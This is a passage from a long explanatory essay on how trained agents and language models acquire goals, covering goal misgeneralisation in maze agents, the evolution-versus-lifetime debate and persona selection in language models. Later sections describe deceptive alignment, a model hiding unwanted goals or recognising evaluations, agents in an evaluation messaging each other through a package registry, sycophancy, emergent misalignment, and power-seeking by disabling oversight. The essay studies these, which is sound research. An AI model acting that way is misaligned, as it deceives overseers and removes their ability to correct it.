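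This looks a lot like Kamin's blocking, with red in place of the noise and the cross in place of the light. Because of this effect, swapping the training order of two goals that shared a feature could change what the agent ended up preferring. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### The red cross and the red ring

A calculation with the Rescorla-Wagner rule illustrates why order can matter, though it does not describe how the agents learned. Suppose a learner repeatedly finds a red cross, worth 1, until it predicts the outcome perfectly. With equal learning rates, red and cross each end up with a strength of 0.5. The next goal is a red ring, also worth 1. Red already contributes 0.5 and ring contributes nothing, so the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Red and ring share the correction equally, which brings red to 0.75 and ring to 0.25. Cross stays at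 0.5 because it was absent.

| Order of training | Red | Blue | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then blue ring | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the learner from the top row must choose between a black cross and a black ring. Black has no strength, so the choice depends on shape, and the learner prefers the cross even though its latest goal was a ring. Someone who had watched only the end of its training would probably have predicted the ring. If the second stage uses a blue ring instead, the two stages share no feature that could interfere, and the two shapes end up equally strong.

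Making the ring more noticeable narrows the gap in strength between the ring and the cross but can't close it. In the second stage, the ring and red together can gain at most the error left over from the first stage, which equals the strength of the cross. The ring gets only part of that gain, so it ends up weaker than the cross.

The learner stays attracted to the cross only because it never reaches one without getting a reward. A few unrewarded visits would weaken the attraction, just as Pavlov's dogs stopped salivating when the metronome no longer led to food. Training on new goals therefore won't remove an old one unless the agent also reaches the old goal and gets no reward.

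### Predicting what an agent will pursue

Brown and Young's own method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million connection strengths with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. The word latent refers to the fact that nobody observes these numbers directly. In the simplest version, the value v of an object is the sum of the numbers for its features, and the chance that the agent reaches it when it is the only object in the maze is:

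p = e^v / (1 + e^v)

The method then simulates the agent's training. At each step it changes the ten numbers in the direction that most increases the chance of reaching the current goal. A second term in the objective, with a weight τ (tau), favours some randomness, so the value of the goal stops rising at 1/τ. Brown and Young's best estimate of τ was 0.698, which puts the limit at 1.43 and the chance of reaching the goal at about 81 per cent. Training on a second goal starts from the numbers learned for the first. If there is a distractor, the simulation also lowers the value of its features, and lowers it more when the agent is more likely to choose the distractor.

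If every feature were equally easy to learn and all the values started at zero, this method would divide the value of a red cross and a red ring exactly as in the worked example, in units of 1/τ. Because some features are easier to learn than others, the method includes a table of saliencies. Its diagonal sets how fast the agent learns about each feature. The other entries represent confusion between features, in which training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another. From the fitted table, Brown and Young calculated a strength for each feature: 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and plus signs, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Leaving confusion aside, a cross would get 66 per cent of the value of a red cross, but a diamond would get only 44 per cent of the value of a red diamond.

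The table, τ and a common starting value add up to 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young chose the numbers that best reproduced the agents' choices, then compared the method with several alternatives. The scores below measure how far the predicted choices were from the real ones, with 0 for a perfect prediction.

| Method | Tested on unseen kinds of training history | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
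|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No confusion between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The right-hand column shows the harder test, because the method had to predict the effect of a second stage from agents that never had one. It did much better than chance, and considerably better than a method that used only the agent's latest goal, so the earlier goal clearly still had an effect.

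The order of the goals added much less. Ignoring it hardly changed the score in the middle column, and Brown and Young accept that order accounts for a fairly small part of the differences between agents. One reason may be that order could seldom make a difference, since only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors had goals that shared exactly one feature.

Brown and Young also report that the method picked the preferred object 87.71 per cent of the time, or 79.03 per cent counting only attempts in which the agent reached one of the two objects. They fitted the method to these same agents, so the figures overstate its accuracy somewhat. But its score was only slightly worse on unseen training histories than on the fitted data (0.153 against 0.151), so memorising the fitted data can't explain much of its success.

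Some psychologists, following John Pearce, think that animals learn about combinations of features as well as the separate features. Brown and Young added combinations to the version without confusion, and its score on unseen histories improved from 0.179 to 0.164. The agents may therefore have learned a little about red crosses as a combination, which a method that only adds up separate features will miss.

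Each training history also had only one agent. Brown and Young argue that the large number of similar histories makes up for this. Their argument is reasonable for averages across many agents but less reassuring for any single agent, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that random numbers alone could change an agent's preference.

### When a wrong goal survives training

Two other recent studies examine when training will correct a wrong goal. Both use regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets.

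In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the attempts and anywhere on the grid in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Then it headed for the top left corner, picking up the cheese on the way if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the last phase.

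Their explanation is that learning favours simple policies until there is enough evidence against them. In simplified form, the theory scores each policy as n × regret + λ × log n, where n is the amount of experience and λ (lambda) measures the policy's complexity, and it favours the policy with the lowest score. Suppose heading for the corner has a regret of 0.1 and a complexity of 10, while heading for the cheese has no regret and a complexity of 50. After 1,000 attempts, the corner scores 169 and the cheese 345, so heading for the corner is favoured. After 10,000, the corner scores 1,092 and the cheese 461, so heading for the cheese is favoured. The theorem is about an idealised learner, not the method engineers use, but the jumps in the grid experiment fit it, because regret fell sharply as estimated complexity rose.

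Here the agent favored the corner only temporarily, because going there reduced its reward in many of its attempts. In Brown and Young's mazes without distractors, a preference for blue diamonds didn't reduce an agent's reward while it was learning about red crosses, so there was little pressure to lose that preference.

A wrong goal can also survive training if it rarely reduces the reward. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 levels out of 100. An agent that always goes to the corner gets 99 per cent of the possible reward, and training may stop there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that agents can learn the wrong goal in this way when training gets close to the highest average reward without reaching it. It proposes minimising the largest regret in any level, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets.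 An agent that always goes to the corner gets nothing in the level where the cheese is elsewhere, so its largest regret is as high as possible, and a program that looks for high-regret levels would keep giving it that one. In grid-world experiments, methods of this kind resisted goal misgeneralisation better than training on randomly chosen levels, though they did not always find the best policy.

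This remedy seems promising where designers can generate suitable levels. It wouldn't have helped in CoinRun if the program that built the levels could only put the coin at the end, because then no level would have distinguished the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end.

### Agents that can think about their goals

In rats, pigeons and maze agents, what a learner already values and which features it picks up easily both affect what it learns from the next reward. Part of this resemblance is mathematical, because any learner that corrects a single total prediction for several features will tend to show blocking. The maze results are therefore good evidence that blocking can occur in an artificial agent's preferences, but only weak evidence that the agent resembles an animal in other ways.

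The particular biases don't carry over. Rats connect taste with illness because their ancestors ate things that made them sick. Brown and Young attribute the influence of shape to the type of network they used, and other networks may well differ.

Their agents also couldn't think about what they were doing. An agent that understands language might notice that red and cross have always gone together, and ask which one its designers meant. It could also work out that it was being tested, and then its choice of object would no longer be a reliable guide to what it valued. The maze experiments can't show how either ability would change the results.

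Reasoning can affect how people generalise. In experiments on peak shift, some people seem to infer a rule, such as "the greener the better", while others judge a new colour by how similar it looks to the old one. *When time matters* cites research suggesting that the shifted peak in human data requires a mixture of both kinds of people. If so, the group's curve would look like a pigeon's even though some of its members had reached their answers in a different way from the pigeon.

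But reasoning doesn't always change the value. The psychologist Martin Seligman once came down with stomach flu a few hours after eating steak with béarnaise sauce. He knew it was flu because a colleague who hadn't eaten the sauce had it too. He also knew Garcia's work and could explain what had happened to him, but he couldn't stand béarnaise sauce for years afterwards.

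## Whether AI training resembles evolution or a lifetime of learning

Seligman's dislike of béarnaise sauce came from both evolution and learning. Over millions of years, selection had favoured animals that readily connect taste with illness, and he learned to dislike that particular sauce after a single night of illness. Anyone who uses animals as a guide to AI has to decide which of these processes AI training more closely resembles, and alignment researchers have argued about this for years.

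In one mapping, evolution is the training process. Its objective is inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of its genes an animal passes on, including copies passed on by relatives it has helped. Human desires are the unintended result. In the other, a lifetime is the training run, the innate reward system is the reward function, and a person's values are the result.

| | Evolution as training | A lifetime as training |
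|---|---|---|
| Process | Natural selection over many generations | Learning by one brain |
| What it changes | The genome | Connections in the brain |
| Objective | Inclusive genetic fitness | Reward from the innate reward system |
| Result | Human desires | One person's values |
| Example of a mismatch | Using contraception | Refusing heroin |

People who think AI training resembles evolution tend to expect that an advanced AI will want things its designers never thought of, while those who think it resembles a lifetime of learning expect its values to have some recognisable connection to what its training rewarded.

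### Evolution as the trainer

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced most of the terms in this debate in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything. Its designer was an optimiser, and so is training, which searches through possible settings of a network for those that perform well.

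Sometimes the network that training finds may itself be an optimiser, for example because it compares plans before it acts. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and call the training process that produced it the base optimiser. Each has its own objective:

θ\* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

In the first line, training finds the network settings, θ, whose policy, π, scores best on the base objective. In the second, the network finds the policy that scores best on its own objective. That objective appears only in the second line, so training affects it only through the behaviour it produces.

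The inner alignment problem is making the two objectives match, and the outer alignment problem is making the base objective match what the designers want. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. If training rewards light, an agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press the button will behave identically, so we can't tell from their behaviour which one training has produced.

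Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as their main example from outside computing. Natural selection favoured fitness and produced brains that can plan, but few people care how common their genes are in the population, and some decide not to have children. In a footnote, they call the comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

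"Risks from Learned Optimization" explains why evolution would give animals goals that stand in for reproductive success. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. An inherited dislike of pain takes much less computation. The paper predicts that complicated training environments will push machines toward stand-ins too, because such environments offer more of them and using them saves more computation.

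Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give a more pessimistic version in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Our ancestors' taste for sweet food led them to energy, but chemists have since made sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost none. Similarly, sexual desire used to lead to children, but contraception has weakened the connection. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI to find its own equivalents of sucralose, which its designers could not predict.

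Yudkowsky had used such examples much earlier, in his essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, which describes hypothetical creatures that care only about genetic fitness. They would have no interest in sex with birth control, and would stop eating sweets as soon as sweets harmed their chances of reproducing. In 2022 he pointed out that the objective of natural selection was simple and exact, and that humans still don't pursue it. He also stressed that humans departed furthest from that objective very late, when they acquired a lot of technology in a short time. Someone who had studied humans 50,000 years ago would have seen them eat, mate and raise children, and might have concluded that they wanted what selection favoured.

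### Genes and brains

Geoffrey Miller compares the same two levels but emphasises how much control genes have kept over brains. He likens the relationship between genes and brains to the one people will have with superintelligent AI. Genes have no senses and change only over generations, while a brain can react in a fraction of a second. Yet the brains of living animals mostly do quite well at getting their genes passed on, because any lineage whose brains did not would have died out.

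Miller doesn't find this very reassuring. Selection produced working reward circuits through trial and error across enormous numbers of animals, and those whose circuits misled them died or left fewer offspring. People can't risk losing control of many superintelligent systems before they get one right.

Miller also disagrees with Hubinger and colleagues about why animals pursue stand-ins for fitness. They suggest that pursuing fitness directly takes too much computation. Miller thinks that brains have plenty of computing power, but that a general desire for fitness would still guide an animal badly because the signs of future fitness are unreliable and arrive too late to learn from. Other animals could also fake these signs, and the animal could learn to trigger them itself.

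A more powerful machine might be able to pursue its training objective directly if computation is the obstacle, but if Miller is right, even a very powerful machine might do better with many specific drives. He adds that an animal's drives often conflict, as when a gazelle wants to eat but also to avoid the lions watching it, and he doubts that one clever reward function could replace them all.

### Pope's objection

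Quintin Pope, one of the developers of shard theory, suggests comparing an AI's training with the learning that forms a person's values over their lifetime. He thinks evolution is the wrong comparison. Selection changed the genome, which sets up a brain's learning rules and reward circuits but does not specify what the brain will learn. Pope argues that once we know how a particular person's brain learns, what it finds rewarding and what has happened to that person, we can learn nothing more about their values from evolution.

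Steven Byrnes drew a similar distinction in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. When engineers train a program to play *Pac-Man*, an outer algorithm edits an inner one, and the inner one plays the game. When the human brain evolved, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the brain was the inner one. But the brain itself keeps learning for decades, whereas a trained *Pac-Man* program may play without learning anything more.

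Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, applies this distinction to the examples of contraception and sweets. In the usual argument, the ancestral environment is training and the modern one is deployment, when people use the finished system. Pope replies that nobody alive today trained in the ancestral environment. A modern child starts with a fresh brain and learns from modern experiences, so ancient and modern humans are two training runs on different data. To test how one trained system behaves in a new situation, we would need to move the same brain from one environment to the other.

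This is a good objection, but it doesn't cover every case. Many women who started taking the contraceptive pill in the 1960s had grown up without it, so growing up with it can't explain why they wanted sex without pregnancy. The pill gave them a new way to act on desires they already had, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares worry about. But no reward in those women's brains measured their genetic fitness, so the example can't show what happens to a learner that receives direct feedback on the intended objective.

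The "sharp left turn" in Pope's title is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while the methods that kept it safe stop working. Supporters of the idea note that human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards. Pope attributes this growth to culture, which lets people pass on some of what they learn. In most animals, what an individual learns is lost when it dies. At a conservative two updates a second, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genome once. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture would gather information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

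He thinks developers would have to do something absurd to repeat this. They would need to build a learner whose own objective left out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process received, and let it run without supervision. In AI, the outer process is the search for good network designs and training settings. He doubts that even all of OpenAI's tuning for GPT-4 used as much computing power as the final training run.

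The condition about supervision now looks less absurd than it did in 2023. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, found a package registry they could all reach. They used it as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An evaluation normally leaves a network's connections unchanged, and a message board falls far short of human culture. But the agents passed on what they had found, though no one had planned for it.

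Pope also prefers the lifetime comparison because it offers more evidence. Humans evolved once, in circumstances that are hard to reconstruct, but billions of people have learned values, and researchers can study people as they learn. In 2022 he gave the human learning process about 60 per cent of the weight in his predictions about an AI's values, evolution about 4 per cent, and other evidence the rest. He called this a rough estimate and later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

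In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about alignment research, he went further and said that the best way to align an AI may be to have it form values by the same process as people, because nobody can list everything that matters in human values. A photograph of a painting reproduces its colours more accurately than a painted copy, but the copy may also reproduce the texture, even if nobody thought to ask for it. Similarly, a process that resembles human learning might preserve things that designers forgot to specify. This helps only if the process resembles human learning in the ways that matter, which is hard to check without knowing what those ways are.

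### Where does the reward system come from?

The most serious reply to Pope is that humans start life with a reward system that selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Developers have no equivalent. If they try many reward functions and keep the one that produces the best-behaved model, their search will look rather like evolution, even if each training run resembles a lifetime of learning.

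Pope answers that developers have other options, such as training a model directly on people's judgements. He also argues that human values don't depend on fine details of the reward system. People who are blind from birth miss all the rewards that depend on sight, and their visual cortex takes on other functions, yet they grow up with ordinary human values. Human brains probably had little chance to evolve ways of handling this, because blindness was such a disadvantage in the past.

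Blind people show that someone can lack some sources of reward without much effect on their values. But they still have touch, hearing, pain and the pleasure of company, so they are weak evidence about a learner with none of the human drives. People who feel very little compassion may be better evidence, because some of them have quite different values from others with a similar upbringing.

The same problem affects one of Pope's more hopeful examples. He argues that someone who grew up loving dogs would be very unlikely to wipe dogs out after gaining great power. His critics accept this but point out that the human reward system already makes it easy to become fond of a dog. The example therefore suggests that a value can survive a large increase in power, but not that training will produce a good one.

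Evolution relies on random mutations, whereas developers can change a reward function in response to a particular misbehaviour. Worryingly, though, both processes keep whatever passes the test. If developers adjust the reward until a model behaves well in evaluations, they may get a model that behaves well everywhere or one that has learned to recognise evaluations.

Byrnes suggests comparing evolution to the programmer rather than to the training process. On this view, natural selection wrote the reward function, and human learning is the training run. An inborn taste for sugar worked well until people made ice cream, and an inborn urge to explore now leads some people to spend their days exploring video games. This comparison keeps Pope's view of learning but also explains why Yudkowsky's examples are worrying, since a programmer can easily write a reward function that works well now but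 stops working well when the world changes.

### Neither mapping produces an agent that wants its objective

Even if AI training resembles a lifetime of learning, an AI may not come to want exactly what its training rewards, just as people can refuse heroin while knowing how rewarding it would be. Pope thinks this kind of mismatch is fortunate, because a powerful AI that always sought reward would probably take control of its own reward signal.

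A lifetime of learning can also teach someone to hide what they want. One of Pope's critics gives the example of a gay man who grows up in a hostile place. After a few bad experiences, he may present himself as heterosexual until he can afford to leave. Other people's reactions have changed his behaviour but not his desires. An AI that developers punish for revealing an unwanted goal might likewise learn to hide the goal.

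The two sides largely agree that a learner need not want what its training measured, but they disagree about whether people could have predicted what it would want instead. It is reasonable to guess that a child who enjoys playing with dogs will like dogs as an adult. Predicting that humans would want sucralose would have been much harder for someone who knew only that selection favours genetic fitness.

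That second prediction is harder partly because the observer has less information. If the observer also knew that early humans had taste receptors that respond to sugar, they could more easily imagine a substance that triggers those receptors without providing energy. In Pope's comparison, the observer knows details about the reward system and the child's experience, while in the evolutionary one, the observer knows only the outer objective. Developers know what reward they are using and can look at the training data, so their position is closer to that of the person watching the child, although AI systems are much less familiar than children.

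In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, one character objects that engineers routinely train systems for specific tasks and get systems that do them. This is true, and any version of the evolutionary argument that predicts otherwise is wrong. However, the CoinRun agent also did its task well until researchers moved the coin, so doing a task well in training doesn't show that a system has learned the intended goal.

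### Testing the two mappings

AI training can be compared with both processes on four points.

| | Evolution | A human lifetime | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genome | Connections in a brain | Connections in a network |
| How often feedback comes | Through survival and offspring, over a whole life | Many times a day | From every token to once per long task |
| Who can inspect and correct the learner | Nobody | Other people, mainly by watching behaviour | Developers, who can also examine the network |
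| Whether the learner could represent the objective | Not until modern biology | Hardly at all in childhood | Yes, if it has learned enough about its training |

The size of the genome favours comparing AI training to a lifetime of learning rather than to evolution. A human genome has about three billion letters. A brain has 86 billion neurons with roughly a thousand connections each, which makes some 86 trillion connections, or nearly 30,000 for every letter. The genome therefore can't set each connection separately. Training can set each connection in a neural network separately, and experience can do something similar in a brain.

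Hubinger and colleagues also noticed this difference. They call DNA an information funnel because selection can shape a brain only through it. They suggest that this funnel favours compact designs, and that a planner with an objective is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. Ordinary deep learning has no such funnel, so by their reasoning evolution may have been more likely than network training to produce mesa-optimisers. However, both processes have other pressures towards compact solutions.

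The feedback in training also resembles that in a lifetime of learning more than that in evolution, though how much depends on the task. Suppose half of a population carries a gene that increases the number of offspring by 1 per cent. One generation later, the gene's share has risen from 50 to about 50.25 per cent. A child who touches a hot stove learns within seconds not to do it again. Language models receive feedback on every token when they learn to predict text, but an agent that works for hours may get a single score at the end. Longer tasks make it harder to tell which actions deserved the reward, just as it is hard to tell what was at fault when an animal dies without offspring. Even then, the agent keeps at least some of what it has learned from one score to the next.

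AI training doesn't closely resemble evolution or a lifetime of learning in how the results can be inspected and corrected. Natural selection has no mechanism for examining a brain and adjusting a worrying desire. Parents can notice such a desire, but only from what a child does and says. Developers can copy a network, test the copies in thousands of situations, measure its internal activity and retrain it. This is the best reason to hope for a better result than evolution's. But developers must be able to recognise an unwanted goal, and a network's internal activity isn't labelled. Even the researchers who found the cheese-tracking channels in the maze agent could only partly redirect the agent.

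The last point probably matters most. As Alex Turner argued about the fear of death, the genome can't directly attach a reaction to a learned concept, and early humans could not learn about genes from what they could see. He added that selection can act only on differences between individuals. If nobody in the ancestral population ever thought about genetic fitness, nobody could have valued it more than anyone else did, so selection could not have favoured valuing it.

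Early humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, but a language model can learn what its designers want from the text it reads. Human departures from fitness are therefore weak evidence about whether training can attach a model's values to a goal it already understands. Understanding a goal is not enough to make a learner adopt it, however. Biologists have understood inclusive fitness since the 1960s, but they learned the concept as adults with desires of their own, and they did not all set out to have as many children as possible. A model that understands its training could also use this knowledge to please its graders while it pursues something else. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and a learner that has no idea of the training objective can't do it.

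### Did evolution fail with humans?

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes the usual assumption in the evolutionary argument that humans are a failure by evolution's measure. It argues that they are a great success, because the rise of human intelligence hugely increased the number of human genes. It adds that if intelligent species often lost interest in reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or early elephants that then died out, but nobody has found any.

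The growth in numbers is hard to dispute, since there are more than eight billion people and perhaps a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. The missing ruins are much weaker evidence, because they might mean that intelligent species rarely stop reproducing, or just that hardly any species before humans became intelligent enough to build a city.

The other side can cite current birth rates. In more than half of the world's countries, women now have fewer than 2.1 children on average, the number needed to keep a population steady without migration. Humans are richer than ever, and many spend their wealth on things other than children. A character in *The Standard Analogy* asks why people would bother to keep DNA if they could one day move their minds to some better material. On this view, the success so far may be due more to limited technology than to any loyalty to genes.

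Part of the disagreement comes from treating fitness as a target. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution has no goals, but grants that the argument can be restated by comparing fitness to a loss function, the number that training is meant to reduce. Fitness is an awkward loss function, though, because selection changes a gene's share relative to its alternatives. If every person in a population has twice as many children, the population grows but no gene gains on another. The human population of eight billion is therefore a success for the species, but it doesn't measure how strongly selection favoured any particular human trait.

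A more modest standard is whether humans still want the things that helped their ancestors reproduce. They largely do. People still want food, sex, friends and status, and many who use contraception later have children because they want them. A critic might say that this lowers the standard until humans meet it. The old desires survived an enormous change in circumstances, which is encouraging for AI designers if training can instil good desires. But the desires also stopped producing the result that selection had favoured them for, which is bad news for a designer who cares about the result.

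Selection also did not have to succeed in every group of animals. If one group developed a taste for something useless, other groups carried on. The same result could be much worse in a single powerful AI system.

### Newer work on evolution and learning

Recent papers draw more on evolutionary theory but don't settle which comparison is better. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) question whether evolution and lifetime learning are separate processes. They discuss theories in which patterns of brain activity compete, and the more successful ones are copied with variations into neighbouring groups of neurons. If these theories are right, something like natural selection could operate within a single lifetime.

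This might help explain where rewards come from. The competing patterns could represent reward functions, in which case a brain could try out new ones within a single lifetime. Pope's division between a genome that sets the rewards and a brain that learns from them would then be too simple. But Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that these mechanisms are hypothetical. Researchers have shown in models that they could work, but this doesn't show that brains use them.

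Hamidi and Deacon also distinguish fitness from the kind of objective used to train networks. An animal only has to survive long enough to reproduce, which it can do in many ways. Training calculates how each connection should change to improve the result, whereas selection makes no such calculation for genes. This is another reason not to treat human desires as the outcome of an ordinary training run that went wrong.

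*Institutional AI* (2026) still uses the older framework. It repeats the claim that mesa-optimisation is likely in capable systems, because an internal search is more compact than a long list of responses and helps with tasks that need planning. These arguments are theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves had said that the conditions for mesa-optimisation were very poorly understood.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that natural selection will act directly on AI systems because they will vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates. Selfish behaviour could then spread even if no system intended it. This argument doesn't require training to resemble evolution. It would apply even to well-trained systems if people later copied the ones that were best at getting themselves used.

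Brennan and colleagues turn this idea into a mathematical model. Copies of an agent repeatedly choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80 per cent of generations the environment rewards completing the task, and in the rest it rewards following the rule. All the copies in a generation face the same conditions, and only those that chose the rewarded action reproduce.

A copy that always chooses the task succeeds most often, but if every copy does so, the whole population disappears in the first generation that rewards conduct. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80 per cent of copies choose the task and 20 per cent choose conduct. If each successful copy leaves two copies, this split multiplies the population by 1.6⁸ × 0.4², or about 6.9, over eight task generations and two conduct generations. An even split keeps the population the same size. But an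 individual that follows the 80–20 mixture is right only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80 per cent if it always chooses the task. Selection on a population can therefore favour behaviour that does not bring each member the most reward.

In the model, agents can also learn the right balance from experience and pass it on to their copies. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialisation when the rewards reflect human judgements. It fits neither of the two mappings, because a copied AI inherits what the original learned, while a child doesn't inherit what its parents learned. The agent counts how often each action has been rewarded. If both counts start at one, and people then reward conduct 90 times and the task ten times, the agent will choose the task with probability 11/102, or about 11 per cent.

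If developers then train the agent where only the task brings a reward, it takes 80 more experiences before it chooses the task half the time. If it had first had ten times as much experience with people, it would take 800. But the change becomes a problem well before the halfway point. In the first case, 20 task-only experiences raise the rate at which it chooses the task from 11 to 25 per cent, and an agent with a limited memory is even easier to change. Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks, which suggested that the training target and the agent's memory both matter. They don't claim that the same mechanisms govern today's language models.

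## Language models learn in the reverse order

The small networks in Brennan and colleagues' experiments started with no knowledge of the world, but a language model has already learned from a large part of the internet before it gets its first reward. By then it can write an essay about bread or hunger, whereas Zitovich's puppies had to eat bread several times before the sight of it made them salivate.

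Animals learned from reward for hundreds of millions of years before any of them could speak. Language models learn language first and are then trained with reward, so reward acts on a system that already has many concepts, including reward, cheating and being tested.

### From text to reward

In pretraining, the model gets a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then checks the real next token and calculates a loss:

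loss = −log(probability the model gave the real next token)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. Over trillions of tokens, the program adjusts the model's connections to lower the loss. The model learns from prediction errors, but nothing in this process corresponds to food or pain. The text is also fixed in advance, so the model's predictions don't affect what comes next.

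Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who all work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explain in *The Persona Selection Model* why this teaches a model so much. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model has to know how to multiply. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, it needs some understanding of ambition and friendship. Marks and his colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way "personas".

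Developers then collect good answers to users' requests and train the model to predict those too, with the same loss. They start training it with reward only after this.

| Stage | What the model learns from | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Books, websites, computer code | The real next token |
| Imitation | Chosen answers to requests | The next token of the chosen answer |
| Preference training | Its own answers | A score that predicts which answers people prefer |
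| Checkable tasks | Its own solutions | A program, such as a set of tests |

In practice, developers mix and repeat these stages. Some also add midtraining, in which the model learns to predict documents that developers have selected or written for the purpose. The model learns from the results of its own output only in the last two rows, often with GRPO or a similar algorithm.

Even at that point, reward often works on behaviour the model has already picked up from text. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic after OpenAI tuned it on users' thumbs-up ratings. The model had already learned how to flatter from human writing, where flattery is common.

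Steven Byrnes pointed out in 2025 that pretraining turns what a model observes into what it does, which doesn't happen in brains. Someone with a rude neighbor learns to predict the neighbor's insults but doesn't automatically start insulting people. A model that has learned to predict insults will produce them whenever they are the most likely continuation. Thorndike's cat clawed the loop because it wanted to get out, whereas a language model can produce the words of a kind nurse or a swindler before any reward has trained it to act like either.

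### Reward as selection

If the model can already produce many kinds of behaviour, reward may mostly change how often each one appears. The mathematics of preference training supports this idea. Engineers usually subtract a penalty when the model drifts away from its earlier self, so that it maximises:

reward − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability)

Here β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that does best gives each answer a probability proportional to:

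old probability × e^(reward/β)

Take three possible replies to a complaint, with β at 0.5:

| Reply | Old probability | Reward | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 90% | 0 | 42.6% |
| Polite | 9% | 1 | 31.5% |
| Polite, and solves the problem | 1% | 2 | 25.9% |

The best reply is now 26 times as common, but a reply that started at zero probability would stay there however high its reward. Tomek Korbak and colleagues showed in 2022 that this formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the old probabilities as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

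The formula describes an ideal result. Real training changes connections that the model also uses for other requests, so a reward for one answer can affect answers to quite different questions. Some developers also weaken or drop the penalty when they train on checkable tasks, which lets the model move further from its earlier behaviour.

Marks and colleagues propose the persona selection model to explain how these effects spread. In this theory, training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Their main evidence is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. A model trained to write insecure code without telling users it was insecure also began to talk about harming people and taking over the world. Writing insecure code and talking this way have little in common as tasks, but a person who secretly puts security holes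 in other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious.

Researchers have found some support for this inside the models. Miles Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strongly controlled emergent misalignment, and they could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by changing it. The pattern was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the assistant from other characters, and it existed before the models were trained as assistants.

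This is good evidence that models reuse what they learned in pretraining, but the reuse may be less complete than it looks. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that reused patterns may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find them more often.

The behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published on the Alignment Forum in December 2025, starts from the training process rather than characters. The idea, as *Physics of RL* summarises it, is that patterns of thinking that go with high reward will become more common during reinforcement learning. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of motivation that could each lead a model to cheat on a coding test.

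| Motivation | Why the model cheats in training | What it might do in use |
|---|---|---|
| It wants reward, or wants training to preserve it | Cheating brings reward | Find new ways to get what it wants |
| It has some long-term goal | A high score helps it get into use, where it can pursue the goal | Seek power, for example by disabling oversight |
| It has many narrow aims, such as passing tests and pleasing users | Passing the test is one of them | Pursue the same aims, but probably not carry out an unfamiliar plan |

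Training can't distinguish between these motivations if they lead to the same behaviour, just as it couldn't with Reynolds's two pigeons. *From personas to intentions* argues that most ways of studying personas have a similar weakness, because they describe a model's behaviour without collecting evidence that would distinguish one motive from another.

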